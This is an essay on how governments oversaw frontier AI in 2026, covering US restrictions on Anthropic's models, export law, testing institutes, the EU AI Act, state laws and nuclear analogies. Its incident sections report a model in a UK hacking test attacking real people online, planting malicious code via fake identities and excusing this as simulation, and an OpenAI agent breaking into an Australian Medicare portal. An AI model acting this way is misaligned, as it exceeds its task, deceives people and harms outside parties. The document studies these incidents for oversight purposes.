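Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the 18 days before its return, no restriction had applied to the Chinese model that could find the same flaws.

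Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of their opinion. If that summary is right, the government's own experts thought well of the old safeguards, which other officials had considered too weak two weeks earlier.

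For models that advance the frontier in ways relevant to national security, the company also promised to give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, assign staff to help them, and provide computing power for their tests. It will also tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks. The government had received some of this under voluntary agreements since 2024, but Anthropic offered considerably more after the government shut down its best product.

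Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began to write a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak scores higher if it lets an attacker do much more than existing tools allow, works for many kinds of attack, needs little skill to use and is easy to find out about. Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. Such a scale would have been useful in June, but the companies are writing the standard that officials may later use to judge them. Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that industry would set such standards if governments did not measure AI themselves.

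OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. A person familiar with the June events told Axios that the government had created "a de-facto licensing regime", and an official confirmed that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration first. Trump had signed an order ten days before the shutdown in which he denied creating any such requirement.

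### The disputed legal basis

Lutnick relied on export law, which Congress wrote to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from hostile countries. The Commerce Department can tell a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for the letter to Anthropic uncertain.

One of the rules that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But his letter covered every foreign national, and he did not explain what the models had to do with military intelligence. He also cited a more fitting law, which allows temporary controls on new technology essential to national security.

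It is harder to say whether using a model counts as an export. Under the rules, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. This would probably apply to a foreign employee of Anthropic who works directly with the model's weights. But a customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or the program. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that the rules do not cover.

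The department's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this, so it could hardly deny that a model's answers can give away something valuable. But engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a finished program's source code, and the rules do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export. It would be odd to treat an AI model's answers more strictly.

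Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an AI company that used Anthropic's models, sued the government on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Anthropic had already complied with the letter within five hours and then negotiated, since it had hundreds of millions of users and a planned share sale, and little to gain from a long lawsuit while its best models were unavailable. It said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

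### The August framework and the September accord

A White House official told Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, that officials had completed the voluntary testing framework by its deadline at the start of August. The framework had become more urgent a few weeks earlier, when AI agents broke into real companies' computers. CBS News reported in September that the administration had not published the framework. The NSA has good reasons to keep its test questions secret, but those reasons hardly apply to the terms on which companies take part.

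On 29 September Trump invited the heads of the leading companies to the White House, where they signed a voluntary safety accord. He asked them for "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

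The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers such as Aschenbrenner had used that term much more narrowly. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The definition could matter if Congress uses it to decide which models a law covers.

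On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). A month later the White House said he had formally established it and had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to report on the risks of AI. Roosevelt's officials had also begun by asking panels of experts for advice. A panel can tell a president what is already known, but other people have to go into the companies to test the next model.

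### The testing centre

The people best placed to do that worked for CAISI. Commerce had signed new testing agreements with frontier companies early in the year, which gave the centre more models to examine, but it had few resources for the work. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. For 2027, the NRC requested almost 90 times as much as CAISI gets.

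The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since then. Some staff have also left. The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the terms the president uses.

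More seriously, the centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI had by then urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, an unusual request from a company whose products the centre examines. The company may have preferred one competent tester to sudden orders from several departments.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Supporters of the change argue that testers closer to the president will have more influence and perhaps a bigger budget. The events of June partly support them. Bessent, Lutnick and the White House made the decisions, and CAISI's favourable view of Fable's safeguards would have been most useful on 12 June, before the letter went out.

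Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work in the public's interest. The fear is reasonable, since the AEC's managers tried to keep the emergency cooling results quiet. They failed partly because researchers talked and a public hearing followed. CAISSI's staff have no such hearing, and outsiders can't tell whether the White House has changed their reports while these remain unpublished. Publishing the reports again would address much of the criticism, even if the staff still answered to the White House.

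### The cryptography findings

Late in the year, AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers based on an internal Claude model's work on lattices, which underlie several codes meant to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack did not break the American standards, but expected the attack to improve. Anthropic published the proofs in a form that a computer can verify, so anyone could check them.

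On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They had told the US government first, and they did not publicly name the algorithms or reveal their methods. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both plan to switch their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

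This time the government could judge what it heard, because the NSA has its own codebreakers. On 2 December the agency had already urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. In December two companies reported their own findings to people who understood the subject at least as well as the companies did, whereas in June officials had taken one company's word about another company's model.

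The *New York Times* reported that the NSA also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Leo Szilard asked physicists for a similar silence in 1939, but his effort failed because Joliot would not agree. The NSA had more influence over the two American companies than Szilard had over Joliot's laboratory in Paris, especially after June. But it still had to ask, because the law has no equivalent of Restricted Data for mathematics.

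The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepted the case for careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The disclosure supports her argument, because two competitors had independently found weaknesses of this kind at about the same time. A pause would still give banks and governments some extra months to replace their old codes, but it would not stop a laboratory elsewhere from finding the same weaknesses.

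## 2025 and 2026: Britain, the European Union and the American states

In Washington in 2026, different officials had the power to stop an AI model and the knowledge to test it. Britain has skilled testers, but they have almost no legal authority. The European Union has a strong law and is still building up its staff. California, New York and Illinois mainly require companies to disclose information.

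### Britain's testers

In 2025 UK AISI's website listed more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Job advertisements in 2025 offered its technical specialists between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, partly as a special allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. Congress gave the AEC similar freedom over pay in 1946. The leading companies pay far more, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, find that the institute has still attracted top technical people.

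They also credit its testers with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But the institute cannot make a company share a model, so it relies on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this arrangement has been under threat. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory powers. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records.

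The British government also accepts help from the companies whose models it tests. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes a package of about £600 million, most of it for defence against health and security threats from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million of credits for using their models in a new biosecurity programme. The credits give ministers another reason to stay on good terms with both firms, though they give the firms no direct leverage over UK AISI's testers because they do not go to UK AISI.

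The institute can at least reach the prime minister quickly. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Unlike Szilard's petition, the letter reached its intended reader within a day, but Burnham's main proposal was to seek an international agreement through the G20 in 2027.

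### The December 2026 hacking test

UK AISI measures AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which imitates a small company with weak defences. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

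Earlier ranges contained a weak route that the designers had planted for a model to find. Zero Energy had none and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend to real companies, so a model could get in only by a route the designers had not intended.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Both models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

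The result has limits. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer would find it harder to use them this way. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup mistake gave the model extra access. A real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack, and a real attacker would have to gain that access first.

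Even so, the tests gave the government its own evidence that OpenAI was right to rate both models "Critical", the company's highest category for hacking ability. Documents alone could not have provided that evidence. The government had much less influence over what OpenAI did next. The institute tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released the model within about a week, and the institute published its results on 1 December.

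The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Once a model succeeds every time, testers can no longer use the range to tell whether the next model is better, except by comparing speed and cost. They must then build another range, and five months is a long time because OpenAI can replace its best model in less time than that.

### When a government test goes wrong

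Testing dangerous models also carries risks for the tester. In July 2026 UK AISI ran a set of hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, which were supposed to find a piece of data in a simulated network. In ten of the runs, models also took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. That person refused. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

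The institute's own choices had made this possible. Its staff had switched off the companies' filters and given the models open access to the internet to see the most that a capable attacker could do. In some runs they had also written the instructions wrongly, so that success appeared to require going outside the task. They had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and did not reconsider it soon enough.

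The activity began on 25 July. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests, but the institute has since been adding it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests.

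In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined why the model had behaved this way. The researchers recreated the challenge in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

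Järviniemi and colleagues advise people who test models to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even though a developer might dismiss it by arguing that the model knew nothing was real. A model can be wrong about what is real, or can use the idea that nothing is real as an excuse.

The institute handled the incident better than the AEC handled its emergency cooling results. It published a detailed account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic separately studied the model's behaviour. But the institute was still the main investigator of its own mistake. A government that gives its testers unrestricted models should probably have someone else inspect how the testers contain those models.

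### The Medicare breach in Australia

OpenAI took much longer to discover and report a similar problem. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, one of its internal agents was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog's summary of press reports, the model reached four government systems.

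OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. Staff at Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of official emails and text messages, reports that the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI's email.

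Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He was right, but the delay had more than one cause. The breach happened on 18 June, American time, 84 days before the email. About 55 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the incident, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. A legal duty to report within a few days would have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 55, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

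Boeing's employees knew about the test that the FAA never heard of, but OpenAI apparently did not know for nearly two months that its agent had broken into a government website. An inspector with the right to read all the company's files would have had to search its logs to discover the break-in. A rule requiring companies to monitor their agents while the agents work might be more useful than a right to inspect files. Australia's government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

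### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union already has such a law. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for general-purpose models. Companies have had duties covering these models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The European Commission can now demand documents from a company and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can request access to the model, including its source code, which is much more than British testers have obtained by asking. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to restrict it, or to withdraw or recall it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent of 2025 turnover would be about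 $12 billion.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, belongs in this category. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Officials can therefore learn of a large model before the public does, if the company intends to sell it in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a code of practice under which they send the AI Office a report on the risks of each such model, but Meta refused to sign.

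The AI Office has fewer staff than these powers suggest. The Commission counted more than 125 in 2025, but many work on other matters, such as research funding and helping European firms adopt AI. In combining this work with oversight, the office resembles the AEC, though it owns no models and the leading companies it oversees are American. In 2025 it sought outside contractors, for about €9 million, to help assess dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Contractors can supply skills quickly, but the office still needs its own experts to choose the tests and judge the results.

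Lawyers disagree about when the Act requires companies to report incidents. Companies that make models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act defines these mainly by their consequences: death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that copies some files from a health portal may not have caused any of these, even if its behaviour is alarming.

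The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and these agents were supposed to stay inside a simulation. However, the Commission's guidelines say a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and companies must manage systemic risk throughout that lifecycle.

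The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy. An internal agent can do as much damage as a released one, and it often has fewer safeguards. But the companies have a reasonable argument from the text, and a court might accept it.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of them as soon as that month. These cases would show whether the AI Office can get technical evidence from a reluctant company and understand the evidence well enough to defend a decision in court.

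### What American states receive

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that this pattern held across the country, where the most demanding state bills failed and more modest ones that copied what companies already did became law.

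SB 53 requires AI developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents, and respect whistleblower protections (Center Forward, 2026). The full duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Ball's warning about thresholds applies here, since a company could reach the frontier with less computing power.

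Some of the information is confidential. Normally every three months, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The state therefore receives information about unreleased models that the federal government stopped requiring when Trump revoked Biden's order.

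The Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods, has to decide which reports are serious and how to respond, but the law does not let it demand a model for testing. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for the largest developers, though a public finding that a company had lied about safety could cost it far more.

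*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence, since regulating too early may produce the wrong rules and waiting too long may leave the public exposed. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but gives officials some means of checking their claims. Singer and his co-writers admit that California needs better ways of evaluating models and must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

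For now the law relies more on trusting companies than on checking them. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, and California's officials might have learned of it only if OpenAI had chosen to mention it in a quarterly summary.

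The job moves of people who worked on the Carnegie report also show how hard it is to keep expertise in one place. By November one of the writers, Michael Chen, had joined the Office of Emergency Services, where he could help implement the law. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had gone to Anthropic, and Ball, who had advised them, to OpenAI.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to have safety plans, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation*. From January 2027 they will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies but not AI models.

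Legislators in Illinois went further. Their bill, which passed almost unanimously, requires an independent auditor to check whether a developer is following its own safety policies (Fortune, 2026). An auditor could catch a company that promised to test its models for a month but tested them for only three days. But the audit would not cover whether the policies were good enough, and a company with vague policies would find it easier to pass.

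### China's registration system

Since 2023, China has required companies to register generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion. Before launch, a company gives the Cyberspace Administration of China information about its training data and the results of its own safety tests. Officials can also question the model through test accounts. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 per cent of a sample of answers are acceptable. The authorities can refuse registration, a power that British testers lack. But the standard concentrates on political content, discrimination and privacy, and companies do not need to register models that they use only internally. Officials may therefore know much more about a chatbot's political answers than about its ability to break into computer networks.

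### The four questions compared

On paper the European Union has the strongest combination of access and authority, but Britain had the better evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Question | Britain | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Models before release, if companies agree | Documents, models and source code, by law | Public safety plans, confidential summaries and incident reports | Company test results and the chatbot itself, before public launch |
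| Expertise | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 staff, many working on other matters | An emergency agency new to AI | Mainly in judging content |
| Means of testing | Its own tests and simulated networks | Its own evaluations, with contractors and outside experts | No right to test models | Questions put through test accounts |
| Authority | None over releases | Can restrict or recall models and impose large fines | Can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Can refuse registration |

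## How far the nuclear comparison holds

Although private companies own the models that governments oversee, politicians, company heads and scholars turn to nuclear history when they argue about AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some compare AI development with the race to build the bomb, and others draw on arms control treaties, international agencies or safety rules for nuclear power stations.

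Critics of the comparison usually list differences: AI is software, it changes faster, private firms lead it, and people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, because nuclear history offers theories of deterrence, warnings from failed plans, and examples of radical proposals that governments once took seriously. This is a fair defence of scholars who use the comparison, but it gives less support to a politician who calls for a new Manhattan Project, because anyone who wants to copy an institution has to show that it would work in the new setting.

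### The case for the comparison

Supporters of the comparison usually begin with the danger. In RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, a nuclear historian recalls that hundreds of experts signed a statement putting the control of AI on a level with preventing nuclear war. Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) prefers the nuclear comparison to the more common ones with electricity and the Industrial Revolution, citing similar systemic risks, brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. Roberto Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asks why people at frontier companies keep building something they think might destroy civilisation, and suggests that the scientists who made the atomic bomb are perhaps the only precedent.

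Both technologies are also dual-use, meaning they can serve peaceful or harmful ends. A reactor can produce electricity and plutonium, and a model that finds software flaws can help people defend a network or attack it.

Haydn Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that government oversight could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies, because training a frontier model takes a huge, expensive and visible site filled with scarce chips. Belfield calculates that by 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. If so, a frontier training run would be as hard for a start-up to hide as a large factory.

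Some critics think the comparison misdescribes the danger. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI Is Not the New 'Manhattan Project'"), the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* column, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation. The fear that civilisation could be destroyed came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, compares AI to a nuclear winter instead of a nuclear war, because AI's harms spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict.

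Several works in Hatz's review express doubt that governments will agree on AI without a shock like Hiroshima. The years before 1945 are a better comparison, because physicists then also had to persuade officials of a danger that nobody had yet seen.

### Three nuclear models

People who invoke the atomic age often confuse three arrangements that gave the government very different roles. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Such a regulator would let companies keep ownership of their models, which a true Manhattan Project would not.

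| Model | Government's job | Companies' job | Similar proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime project, 1942 to 1946 | Order, pay for and own the plants and the bomb | Build and run the plants under contract | The US-China commission's "Manhattan Project-like program" |
| Postwar monopoly, 1946 to 1954 | Keep everyone else from owning fissile material or the plants that make it | Run the plants under contract | Using the Defense Production Act so that only one project can train frontier models |
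| Licensing of private reactors, from 1954 | Judge and inspect machines that other people own | Design, pay for and own the reactors | Altman's Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI |

Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She identifies three parts of the analogy that people have examined too little: the Manhattan Project framing, safety, and command and control, meaning who can decide to use the technology. Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the Manhattan Project framing in February 2025, when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants to give the government space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, but a crash programme to build it sooner would tend to leave less of both.

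The safety part of the analogy comes almost entirely from the licensing period, since Groves had no outside regulator to satisfy. Some of the scholars Hatz reviews want AI developers to follow the rule for reactors, whose owners must show that the risk is below an agreed level before going ahead. AI companies would struggle to do that today because their tests cannot rule out some dangerous abilities. The AEC's applicants had a similar but milder problem with emergency cooling.

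### Who held the knowledge

It is too simple to contrast a wartime government that understood nuclear technology with a modern one that does not understand AI, as Zhang Zhipeng does in a newspaper article on the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for using AI in science. In *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, Zhang (2025) writes that Washington seized the land, hired the scientists and set the agenda in the 1940s, but now buys services that it does not "own, control or even understand".

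The government seized the land, but contractors employed most of the scientists and engineers, and still did under the Atomic Energy Commission. The government's advantage was that these contractors worked for it. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, could read their files and send in a second group of experts to check the first, and the contractors had no product of their own to protect from him.

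That advantage shrank after 1954, when regulators had to rely partly on the reactor manufacturers' own tests. In this respect, the AI testing institutes are much more like the regulators of 1970 than like Groves.

The US government also did not keep all its nuclear research secret. One study in Hatz's review, by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines how Soviet spies got round the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concludes that even an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos would lose its main ideas to rivals, who would stay close behind. He therefore advises against leaving safety research until just before someone builds very powerful AI, because a small lead would not allow enough time for it.

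### Who paid and owned

Zhang's main criticism is that the American state has gone from "sovereign owner" to "mere tenant". The order creating the Genesis Mission requires the energy secretary to secure access to companies' proprietary data and to write policies on who will own the results. It also uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times, which Zhang takes as a sign that the mission has no guaranteed funding.

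The phrase is weaker evidence than it looks, since a president cannot spend money that Congress has not approved, and executive orders routinely include similar wording. Calling the government a "tenant" is also only partly right. It does not own the general-purpose models, but it still owns the national laboratories and the data that the companies use there. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* makes a more practical complaint, that officials choose the partners first and settle the ownership terms afterwards. DuPont also began work before it had a full contract, but it wanted neither profit nor patents, so the government had little to lose by settling the terms later.

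Tooze, too, thinks the real difference lies in political economy. The Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising, funded first by technology companies' cash and later by Wall Street. The main figures are now businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of existential risk and call for rules on the pace of development, listeners immediately suspect them of trying to protect a fragile monopoly.

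This argument is persuasive for 1943 but much less so for 1957, when reactor manufacturers were bargaining with the government over insurance and the AEC was promoting the industry it regulated. Tooze himself notes that much of the money for the nuclear arms race went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the race between 1940 and 1996. Prices have roughly doubled since then, making the average nearly $200 billion a year in today's dollars. Four technology companies plan to spend more than three times that annual amount in 2026, though not all of it on AI.

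Private ownership of AI companies is a strong argument against proposals that assume the government can direct AI development as Groves directed the Manhattan Project, but not against the licensing model, which Congress designed for privately owned reactors.

### Chips and uranium

During the wartime project and the postwar monopoly, the government controlled an essential physical material. Whether AI has an equivalent is probably the most important technical question in the dispute.

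Justin Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that software is much harder to control than physical goods, and that export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse. A smuggler has to get a centrifuge past customs, but a thief can copy a model's weights and send them over the internet. The owners still have the original, so they may not notice the theft.

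Belfield compares the supply chains for nuclear equipment and AI chips. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item on the dual-use list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. The list covers equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, such as certain pumps and machine tools. By contrast, many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips.

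The finding compares chips with nuclear equipment, not with fissile material. Four suppliers, one each from Russia, China and France and one owned jointly by British, Dutch and German interests, enrich nearly all the uranium sold for power stations. Having few makers also does not guarantee control over chips, because they go to many customers and are harder to detect than uranium or plutonium, which are radioactive. Inspectors would do better to look for the large cluster and power supply that frontier training requires.

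The comparison with uranium weakens further once training is over. The economist Karl Muth has long defended the minority view that the scarcity and careful custody of fissile material protect the world better than secrecy about bomb design (*Open-Source Nukes*, 2025). If Muth is right, a published bomb design does limited harm, because its readers still have to find the uranium or plutonium. Someone who downloads a model's weights already has the finished product, and needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer used to train it. Hatz reports that even supporters of chip controls recognise this as a danger with no direct nuclear parallel.

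Sherman and Belfield can both be right, because control over chips gives governments some power to decide who trains the next frontier model but little power over copies of models that have already been trained.

Belfield also says his case would be undermined if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if more efficient methods greatly reduced the need for computing power, or if companies could spread training across many sites. The evidence since 2024 is mixed. Bengio and colleagues found that more of the recent gains come after the main training run. Using extra computing power to run a model still takes chips, but companies can spread that work over many data centres, so officials cannot watch for it as they can for one conspicuous training run.

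### One use or many

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), thinks a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. The essay describes basing AI policy on the nuclear analogy as "conceptually flawed", mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Hospitals, banks and armies can all use the same model, whereas nuclear bombs have no ordinary civilian use.

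The objection is strongest against a state monopoly. In 1946 Congress could reserve atomic energy for the government with little disruption, because there was no commercial industry to close down. A similar law for AI would take away a tool that businesses throughout the economy already use. But a licensing system need not cover those businesses. The NRC regulates reactors and leaves the factories that buy their electricity to other agencies. Sector-specific rules would miss some dangers of a general-purpose model, since a banking regulator has no authority over a hacker who uses the model to attack a bank.

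A technology with many uses is also harder to inspect. One study that Hatz describes draws this lesson from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. It argues that inspectors must be able to tell permitted systems from banned ones. An operator can adapt a plant that makes reactor fuel to make bomb material, but inspectors can take a sample of the uranium and report its level of enrichment.

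AI has no comparable number. In the dispute over Fable 5, officials saw a route to hacking, while an outside expert saw everyday defensive work. The same request could be either, depending on who sent it and why.

### How fast the technology changes

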